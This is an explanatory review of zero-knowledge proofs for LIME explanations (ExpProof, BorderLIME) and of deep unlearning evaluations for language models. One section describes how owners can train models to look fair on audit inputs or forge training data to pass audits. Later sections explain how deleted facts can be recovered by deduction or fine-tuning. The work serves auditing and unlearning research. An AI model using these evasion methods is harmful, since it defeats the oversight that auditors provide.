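ExpProof replaces these consistency checks with a zero-knowledge proof. Yadav developed it with Boneh, Chaudhuri and Stanford's Evan Laufer, and they presented it at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in July 2025. The owner commits to the model's weights, as in FairProof, and either publishes the explanation method's settings or commits to them too.

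The explanation method is LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near that input. LIME generates $n$ random points $z_i$ around the input $x$, asks the model $f$ for its prediction at each, and gives nearby points more influence. It then solves

$$\min_w\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-w^\top z_i\bigr)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad \pi_i=e^{-\lVert x-z_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

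The first term measures how badly the linear model fits. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes many of them to zero, a technique called LASSO. The features with the largest remaining coefficients are the explanation.

An owner who controlled the random points could generate many sets and keep the one that gave the most favorable result. In ExpProof, the owner commits in advance to a secret random number, $r_p$, and the customer sends another, $r_v$, with the query. A hash function turns their sum into the random points, so neither side can choose the points. The proof confirms that the owner used the right numbers without revealing $r_p$.

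Proof systems work with whole numbers and handle functions such as the exponential badly, so the owner proves that each value matches an entry in a precomputed lookup table. A similar table converts evenly spread random numbers into random numbers that follow a bell curve (Gaussian). ExpProof uses an existing proof of inference for the model's predictions. With 300 random points, the owner must prove 301 predictions, one for each point and one for the customer.

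Instead of repeating a LASSO solver's steps inside the proof, Yadav and colleagues check the finished solution, using the duality gap. Put the points, scaled for distance, in a table $X$ and the model's answers, scaled in the same way, in a list $y$. Every LASSO problem has a companion, called its dual:

$$p(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad d(v)=-\frac n2\lVert v\rVert^2-v^\top y$$

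If every entry of $X^\top v$ has absolute value at most $\alpha$, then $d(v)$ is at most the minimum of $p$. So if the owner supplies a $w$ and such a $v$ with $p(w)-d(v)\le\epsilon$, then $p(w)$ is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum.

One point with $X=1$, $y=3$ and $\alpha=1$ gives $p(w)=\frac12(w-3)^2+|w|$. The permitted value $v=-1$ gives $d=2.5$. If the owner submits $w=1.9$, then $p=2.505$, and the gap of 0.005 shows that the solution is nearly optimal. If the owner tries to hide the feature by submitting $w=0$, then $p=4.5$, and no permitted $v$ can bring the gap below 2.

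The tolerance $\epsilon$ is necessary because rounding to whole numbers prevents an exact solution. It also gives the owner some freedom, since two solutions with almost the same score may rank closely matched features differently.

### BorderLIME

LIME explains little about the decision on an applicant who is far from the cut-off. If the model refuses everyone in the neighbourhood, the linear model LIME fits has no change of decision to explain. BorderLIME first looks for a nearby point with the opposite label and runs LIME there.

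An earlier version of this idea searched through expanding rings of random points, which would need too many proofs of inference. Yadav and colleagues instead search along a few random straight lines, taking steps of a fixed length until the label changes, and use the closest point where it changes. They recommend a step no longer than the model's stability radius, the distance within which no applicant's prediction changes. FairProof's methods could help compute this radius. But if even one possible applicant is next to the cut-off, the radius is close to zero and the search is too slow to be practical. In the experiments, they chose the step by trial and error from six lengths between 0.01 and 0.15.

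### Costs and accuracy

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on Adult, Credit Default and German Credit. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests with five or six trees. They used 300 random points and returned the five most important features. The table gives the computational overhead for Gaussian points with equal influence, the variant they consider most practical.

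| Model | Method | Minutes to generate the proof | Seconds to verify it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 | 0.11 | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 | 0.30 | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 | 0.14 | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 | 0.44 | 17.25 KB |

The resource requirements hardly varied between datasets, whereas FairProof's depend on the shape of the model around each applicant. Weighting the points by distance raised the time for standard LIME on neural networks to at most about 1.5 minutes. Converting the networks to whole-number arithmetic reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point.

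Yadav and colleagues measured how faithful the explanations were by comparing the linear model's predictions with the original model's at 1,000 points near the applicant. The variants of standard LIME scored about the same, and BorderLIME did at least as well. Using 5,000 random points instead of 300 improved the match, but they report the resources needed to generate proofs only for 300.

When the model rejects everyone nearby, a linear model that also rejects everyone gets a perfect score on this measure without explaining anything.

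### What a proved explanation can still hide

ExpProof answers only part of the objection from Bordt and colleagues. It stops the owner from changing the method or its settings for particular customers. But unless a regulator prescribed the settings, an owner could try many before making the commitment and choose the most convenient ones. The proof also cannot show that LIME's explanation is faithful to the model.

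A more serious problem is a model that the owner has trained to look harmless. Bordt and colleagues point out that an owner can alter a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs without affecting its decisions about real people. LIME's random points can include many unrealistic combinations of features. A single committed model could therefore discriminate against real applicants but show no bias on these artificial inputs, and ExpProof would produce a valid proof of the harmless-looking explanation. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) similarly inflated influence scores by tampering with the model's training.

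Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that preventing such attacks requires a zero-knowledge proof of training. Later work suggests that such a proof might not be enough. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) forged the training data without changing the training procedure. One of their models passed an audit with over 99% accuracy on the audit dataset, but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

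Luck and colleagues attacked audits of accuracy, group fairness and privacy, not explanations, and they classify FairProof as resistant. But their attack relies on knowing the audit procedure in advance, and an owner who uses ExpProof knows exactly how LIME will choose its points. They propose auditing on data independent of both the model and its training data.

Researchers are also developing proofs of how much each training example is worth. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses a score that depends only on how training examples rank by distance from a test example, so it avoids retraining the model on every possible subset of the data.

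An auditor can also get help from a dishonest owner without using explanations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies audits that estimate a proportion, such as XAudit's sensitivity score. In its simplest protocol, the owner evaluates a large sample and reports every result, and the auditor rechecks a few at random. To shift the proportion by one percentage point, the owner has to falsify at least 1% of the results. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor needs about 100 evaluations to catch this, compared with 10,000 when working alone. The auditor must still be able to query the real model, which a commitment and proofs of inference could guarantee.

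Even a genuine explanation is useful only if somebody can act on it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that explanations rarely affect real-world work and that people often generate and then discard them. Moshkovitz also coauthored XAudit. Neither XAudit nor ExpProof includes a test with real applicants, so it remains unknown whether a list of five features would help someone contest a refusal.

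## Deep unlearning: can a language model still deduce what it was made to forget?

Machine unlearning removes chosen data or facts from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Deleting one fact may achieve little, because the model can still hold other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* tests how well existing methods handle this problem. Ruihan Wu of UC San Diego led the work, with Yadav, Chaudhuri and Carnegie Mellon's Russ Salakhutdinov. They released the paper in October 2024 and revised it in November 2025. It appeared at SaTML 2026, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

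In the revised version, no method both scored above 0.8 on Success-DU, the paper's measure of whether deep unlearning succeeded, and kept accuracy on the remaining facts at 80% or more.

### Reasons to delete a fact

A person may ask a company to erase their data under the GDPR, or a publisher may object that a model has absorbed copyrighted text. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives unsafe content, such as instructions for building weapons, as another reason for unlearning. Retraining a large model without the offending text usually costs too much.

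Some researchers consider unlearning successful if the resulting model behaves like one that never saw a person's records. An outsider can hardly check this from the model's answers, which is why XAudit leaves out data deletion. Wu, Yadav and their coauthors instead consider unlearning successful if the model no longer supplies a given fact when asked. That fact may have reached the model through many documents.

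### Facts, rules and what follows from them

In the paper, a fact is a triplet of two objects and the relation between them. The triplet (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The facts that a model holds make up its knowledge base, $K$. A rule says that certain facts together imply another, for example:

$$(X,\text{husband},Z)\;\wedge\;(Y,\text{father},Z)\;\rightarrow\;(X,\text{child},Y)$$

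If X's husband is also Y's father, then Y is X's child. Suppose a company makes a language model forget that Wyatt is Camila's child, but the model still answers that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who asks about those two relationships can work out the deleted fact, even if the model does no reasoning itself.

The *deductive closure* of a knowledge base, $\Omega(K,R)$, contains every fact in $K$ and everything that the rules $R$ allow someone to deduce from them, including deductions from earlier deductions. If a method removes the set of facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

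$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\,R)$$

Removing the target but leaving it in the closure is superficial unlearning.

A method could meet this condition by deleting the whole knowledge base, so Wu and colleagues also define a *minimal deep unlearning set*. Removing all of such a set makes the target impossible to deduce, but removing only part of it does not. The Ross family example has two of these sets. Each contains the target and one of the two supporting facts, either Camila's marriage or Wyatt's father.

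### Recall, accuracy and Success-DU

Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed. Where there are several minimal sets, the calculation uses the set $U^*$ that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside $U^*$ that the model keeps:

$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|},\qquad \text{Accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}$$

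With only the three facts and the one rule above, the scores are as follows:

| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Is the target still deducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Target and the marriage | 1 | 1 | No |
| All three | 1 | 0 | No |

For a single target, a recall of 0.8 is a failure, because somebody can still deduce the target whenever recall is below 1. If a method prevents anyone from deducing the target, the facts it removed must include a whole minimal set, which makes recall exactly 1. The revised paper's third metric, Success-DU, measures whether deep unlearning succeeded instead of how much of a minimal set the method removed.

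Accuracy is also incomplete. It leaves out the facts in $U^*$, so losing them doesn't lower the score. In the paper's family data, properly deleting one fact can mean deleting more than ten, and this loss would matter to a user who needed the supporting facts.

Finding the best minimal set exactly can be NP-hard, which in practice means too slow for large problems. Wu and colleagues therefore build sets at random. They start with the target and list every combination of facts that implies it. From each combination that is still intact, they pick one fact to remove. They then do the same for each fact they picked, since the rules might restore it. Finally, they try putting the facts back one at a time and leave out only those that would make the target deducible again. Repeating this with different random choices gave between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. The procedure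 can miss the set that fits a method best, so the measured recall may be somewhat too low.

### A family of 100 invented people

Wu and colleagues built their own test data because the real knowledge bases they looked at had too many gaps. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. The data they built describe 100 fictitious people in a family network of four generations. The first version has 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about families. They trained each model on questions and answers until it had memorised these facts, then tried to delete 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

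They compared four methods, each with a setting that controls how strongly it acts:

- *Gradient ascent* runs training backwards on the target, so that the model becomes worse at producing it.
- *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) makes the target less likely than it was in the original model, while limiting how far the new model drifts from the old one.
- *Task vector* trains a copy of the model too heavily on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.
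- *Who's Harry Potter* also trains such a copy, but leaves the weights alone and lowers the probability of any word that the copy favours more than the original does.

The revised version adds MQuAKE, an existing dataset of real-world facts. Each deduction in MQuAKE takes one step, while the family data allow chains of several deductions. Wu and colleagues used MQuAKE with two more models, GPT-J-6B and Vicuna-7B.

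### How much else disappears

The first version of the paper gives the most detailed figures. They show the average accuracy that remains once a method reaches a recall of at least 0.8, the lenient standard described above.

| Model (parameters) | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
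| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The best figure, 0.77, means that the model lost about 160 of its 700 or so other facts when one was deleted. When Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove only the target fact, there was no significant loss of accuracy. So the methods can delete a fact, but they have no way to find the few supporting facts that matter, and applying them more strongly damages other facts roughly according to their similarity to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but fell to about 0.6 for family relationships.

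Who's Harry Potter does badly because it lowers only the scores of words that the overtrained copy favours. Raising the method's strength setting doesn't change the scores of other words. Wu and colleagues raised it to 100 million, and recall still levelled off at a low value.

The other three methods kept roughly 0.1 more accuracy on the Llama models than on the smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts relate. That may explain the gap, but the four models also differ in their original training and in how the researchers fine-tuned them.

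### What the rules leave out

Deep unlearning is defined relative to a list of rules, but someone trying to recover a fact can also use patterns that aren't on the list. In the family data, for example, children have their father's surname and usually the birthplace of one parent. Someone who knew this could make a good guess at Wyatt Ross's father from surnames and birth years alone. None of the 48 rules covers this inference, so a perfect score would not rule out such a guess.

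The rules can also lead to false conclusions. In real families, a husband's son may be his wife's stepson, so the rule about Camila would give only a probable answer. Two of the ten rules for "child" in the paper's first version look wrong. One infers that B is A's child when C is A's child and C is B's wife, which would make every son-in-law a son. This is probably a misprint, since both rules would make sense with the variables swapped, and the paper's own example would then follow from them in two steps. If the experiments used the rules as printed, some of the minimal sets contain facts that don't support any valid deduction.

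The definition also ignores what people can learn elsewhere. If Camila's marriage is on the public record, deleting it from the model protects nobody, and the company has to delete who Wyatt's father is instead. Both choices score equally well on the metrics. To choose correctly, the company would need to know what an outsider already knows, and it will rarely have more than a rough idea.

Wei, Niu and colleagues, including Ruihan Wu and Chaudhuri, address uncertain deductions in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025). They represent related facts as a graph and give each fact a confidence score. A powerful language model then reasons over the remaining facts to judge whether the unlearning worked. This method handles the stepson example better than a fixed rule can, but the result depends on the model used as the judge.

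### How the facts got into the model

The first version of the family test presents each fact to the model as a separate question and answer. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri show that this choice affects the results. They trained models on different wordings of the same facts, using a later edition of the family data with 862 facts and a set of facts about invented authors, then applied gradient ascent and task vectors to every model. Their study covers the removal of the chosen facts, but not of other facts that imply them.

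Facts the models had seen in three paraphrases were harder to delete than facts they had seen in one. But when the researchers paraphrased every fact, including those they wanted to keep, unlearning worked better overall. They think varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way.

Putting several facts into one passage had a much larger effect. The researchers scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention, with 0.5 meaning that the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate. Training on single paraphrased facts generally gave scores of about 0.6 or more. When each passage mixed facts to delete with facts to keep, nearly every score fell to around 0.5. Deleting whole passages, or a fact that had its own sentence, was easier.

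Ordinary text usually looks like those passages. A biography mentions a person's children and career in the same paragraph, sometimes in the same sentence. The family test presents facts one by one, so it may be easier than the real task, yet the methods still fail it. The evidence is indirect because these models learned the facts in fine-tuning, not in their original training.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest keeping facts that people may later want deleted apart from the rest of the training text. They admit that these facts are hard to identify in advance. Some celebrities would want a model to drop the family details on their Wikipedia pages, and others would prefer to keep them there.

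### Cutting the supporting facts

The methods that Wu and colleagues tested aim only at the target. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, built one that also aims at its supporting facts. They call it DUMIC, and it decides which facts to delete before handing the list to an existing unlearning method. It works in three stages:

1. *Search.* Starting from one object in the target, DUMIC repeatedly asks the model for related people and things until it reaches the other object. It also reads candidates from the model's intermediate layers, where names can turn up that the answer leaves out.
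2. *Select.* A language model checks whether the facts on each path really support the target. DUMIC then keeps the paths whose facts the original model holds with enough confidence.
3. *Sever.* Each remaining fact gets a weight equal to the model's confidence in it. DUMIC looks for the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path, known as a minimum cut.

Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and the only two paths to it run through their father Arthur and their mother Molly. The model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.6 that he is Ginny's. The figures for Molly are 0.8 and 0.7. The cut with the lowest total confidence, 1.3, removes the two facts about Ginny's parents and keeps the two about Ron's.

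Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter books, using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. These are much larger and newer models than those in the original study. For each, they deleted the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, all together. The path score below runs up to 1 and measures how far the supporting paths have weakened. A path gets full marks if the model answers any question on it wrongly. These are the results with gradient ascent:

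| Model | What the researchers deleted | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
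| Gemma | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Gemma's perfect path score reflects general damage to the model, which answered none of the nearby questions as before and scored zero for reasoning, so it got the supporting facts wrong as well. The minimum cut avoided this damage and still weakened the paths more than deleting the targets alone did. Wang and colleagues found the same improvement in path score with all five unlearning methods they tried, on both models. On Qwen, though, about a quarter of the nearby answers changed.

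None of these scores shows that a target is safe. The path score is an average, but one intact path is enough to recover a fact. Qwen's targets had about 32 verified paths each, so a score of 0.926 could easily leave two or three paths per target usable. Wang and colleagues do not report Success-DU, and their figures can't be compared with the 0.8 threshold in the earlier paper. Oddly, deleting only the targets already gave Qwen a score of 0.8. Perhaps many of the 100 targets supported one another, since all came from the best-connected part of the same story.

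The search also misses some paths. On Gemma, it found usable paths for 93% of the targets, and about half as many paths in total as a search of a reference graph built from the books. On Qwen, the average path score over the five methods worsened from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues think the extra targets may have had more paths that the search missed. A company that received thousands of deletion requests would be far outside the range they tested.

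Their test also relies on multiple-choice questions. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a review of twelve unlearning methods, concludes that accuracy on such questions gives only a narrow view of whether unlearning has worked. A model might pick the wrong option and still give the right answer when writing freely.

### Whether deleted facts come back

Every score so far depends on what a model answers straight after unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper from ICML 2026, found that in many cases a small amount of fine-tuning restored the original behaviour, which suggests that the unlearning had suppressed the information without erasing it. The researchers compared the models' internal representations before unlearning, after it and after the extra training, and sorted the outcomes by whether the forgetting was reversible and whether it severely damaged the model's general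 abilities. They found it exceptionally hard to achieve permanent forgetting without wider harm, and identified one case that seemed to qualify.

This matters for deep unlearning because Wu and colleagues count a fact as removed when the model no longer answers the question about it correctly. A supporting fact that they count as removed might return after fine-tuning and make the deduction possible again. Only someone who can train the model could recover the fact this way, so the danger is greatest when a company publishes its weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. By contrast, deducing Camila's child from her husband and Wyatt's father takes two ordinary questions.
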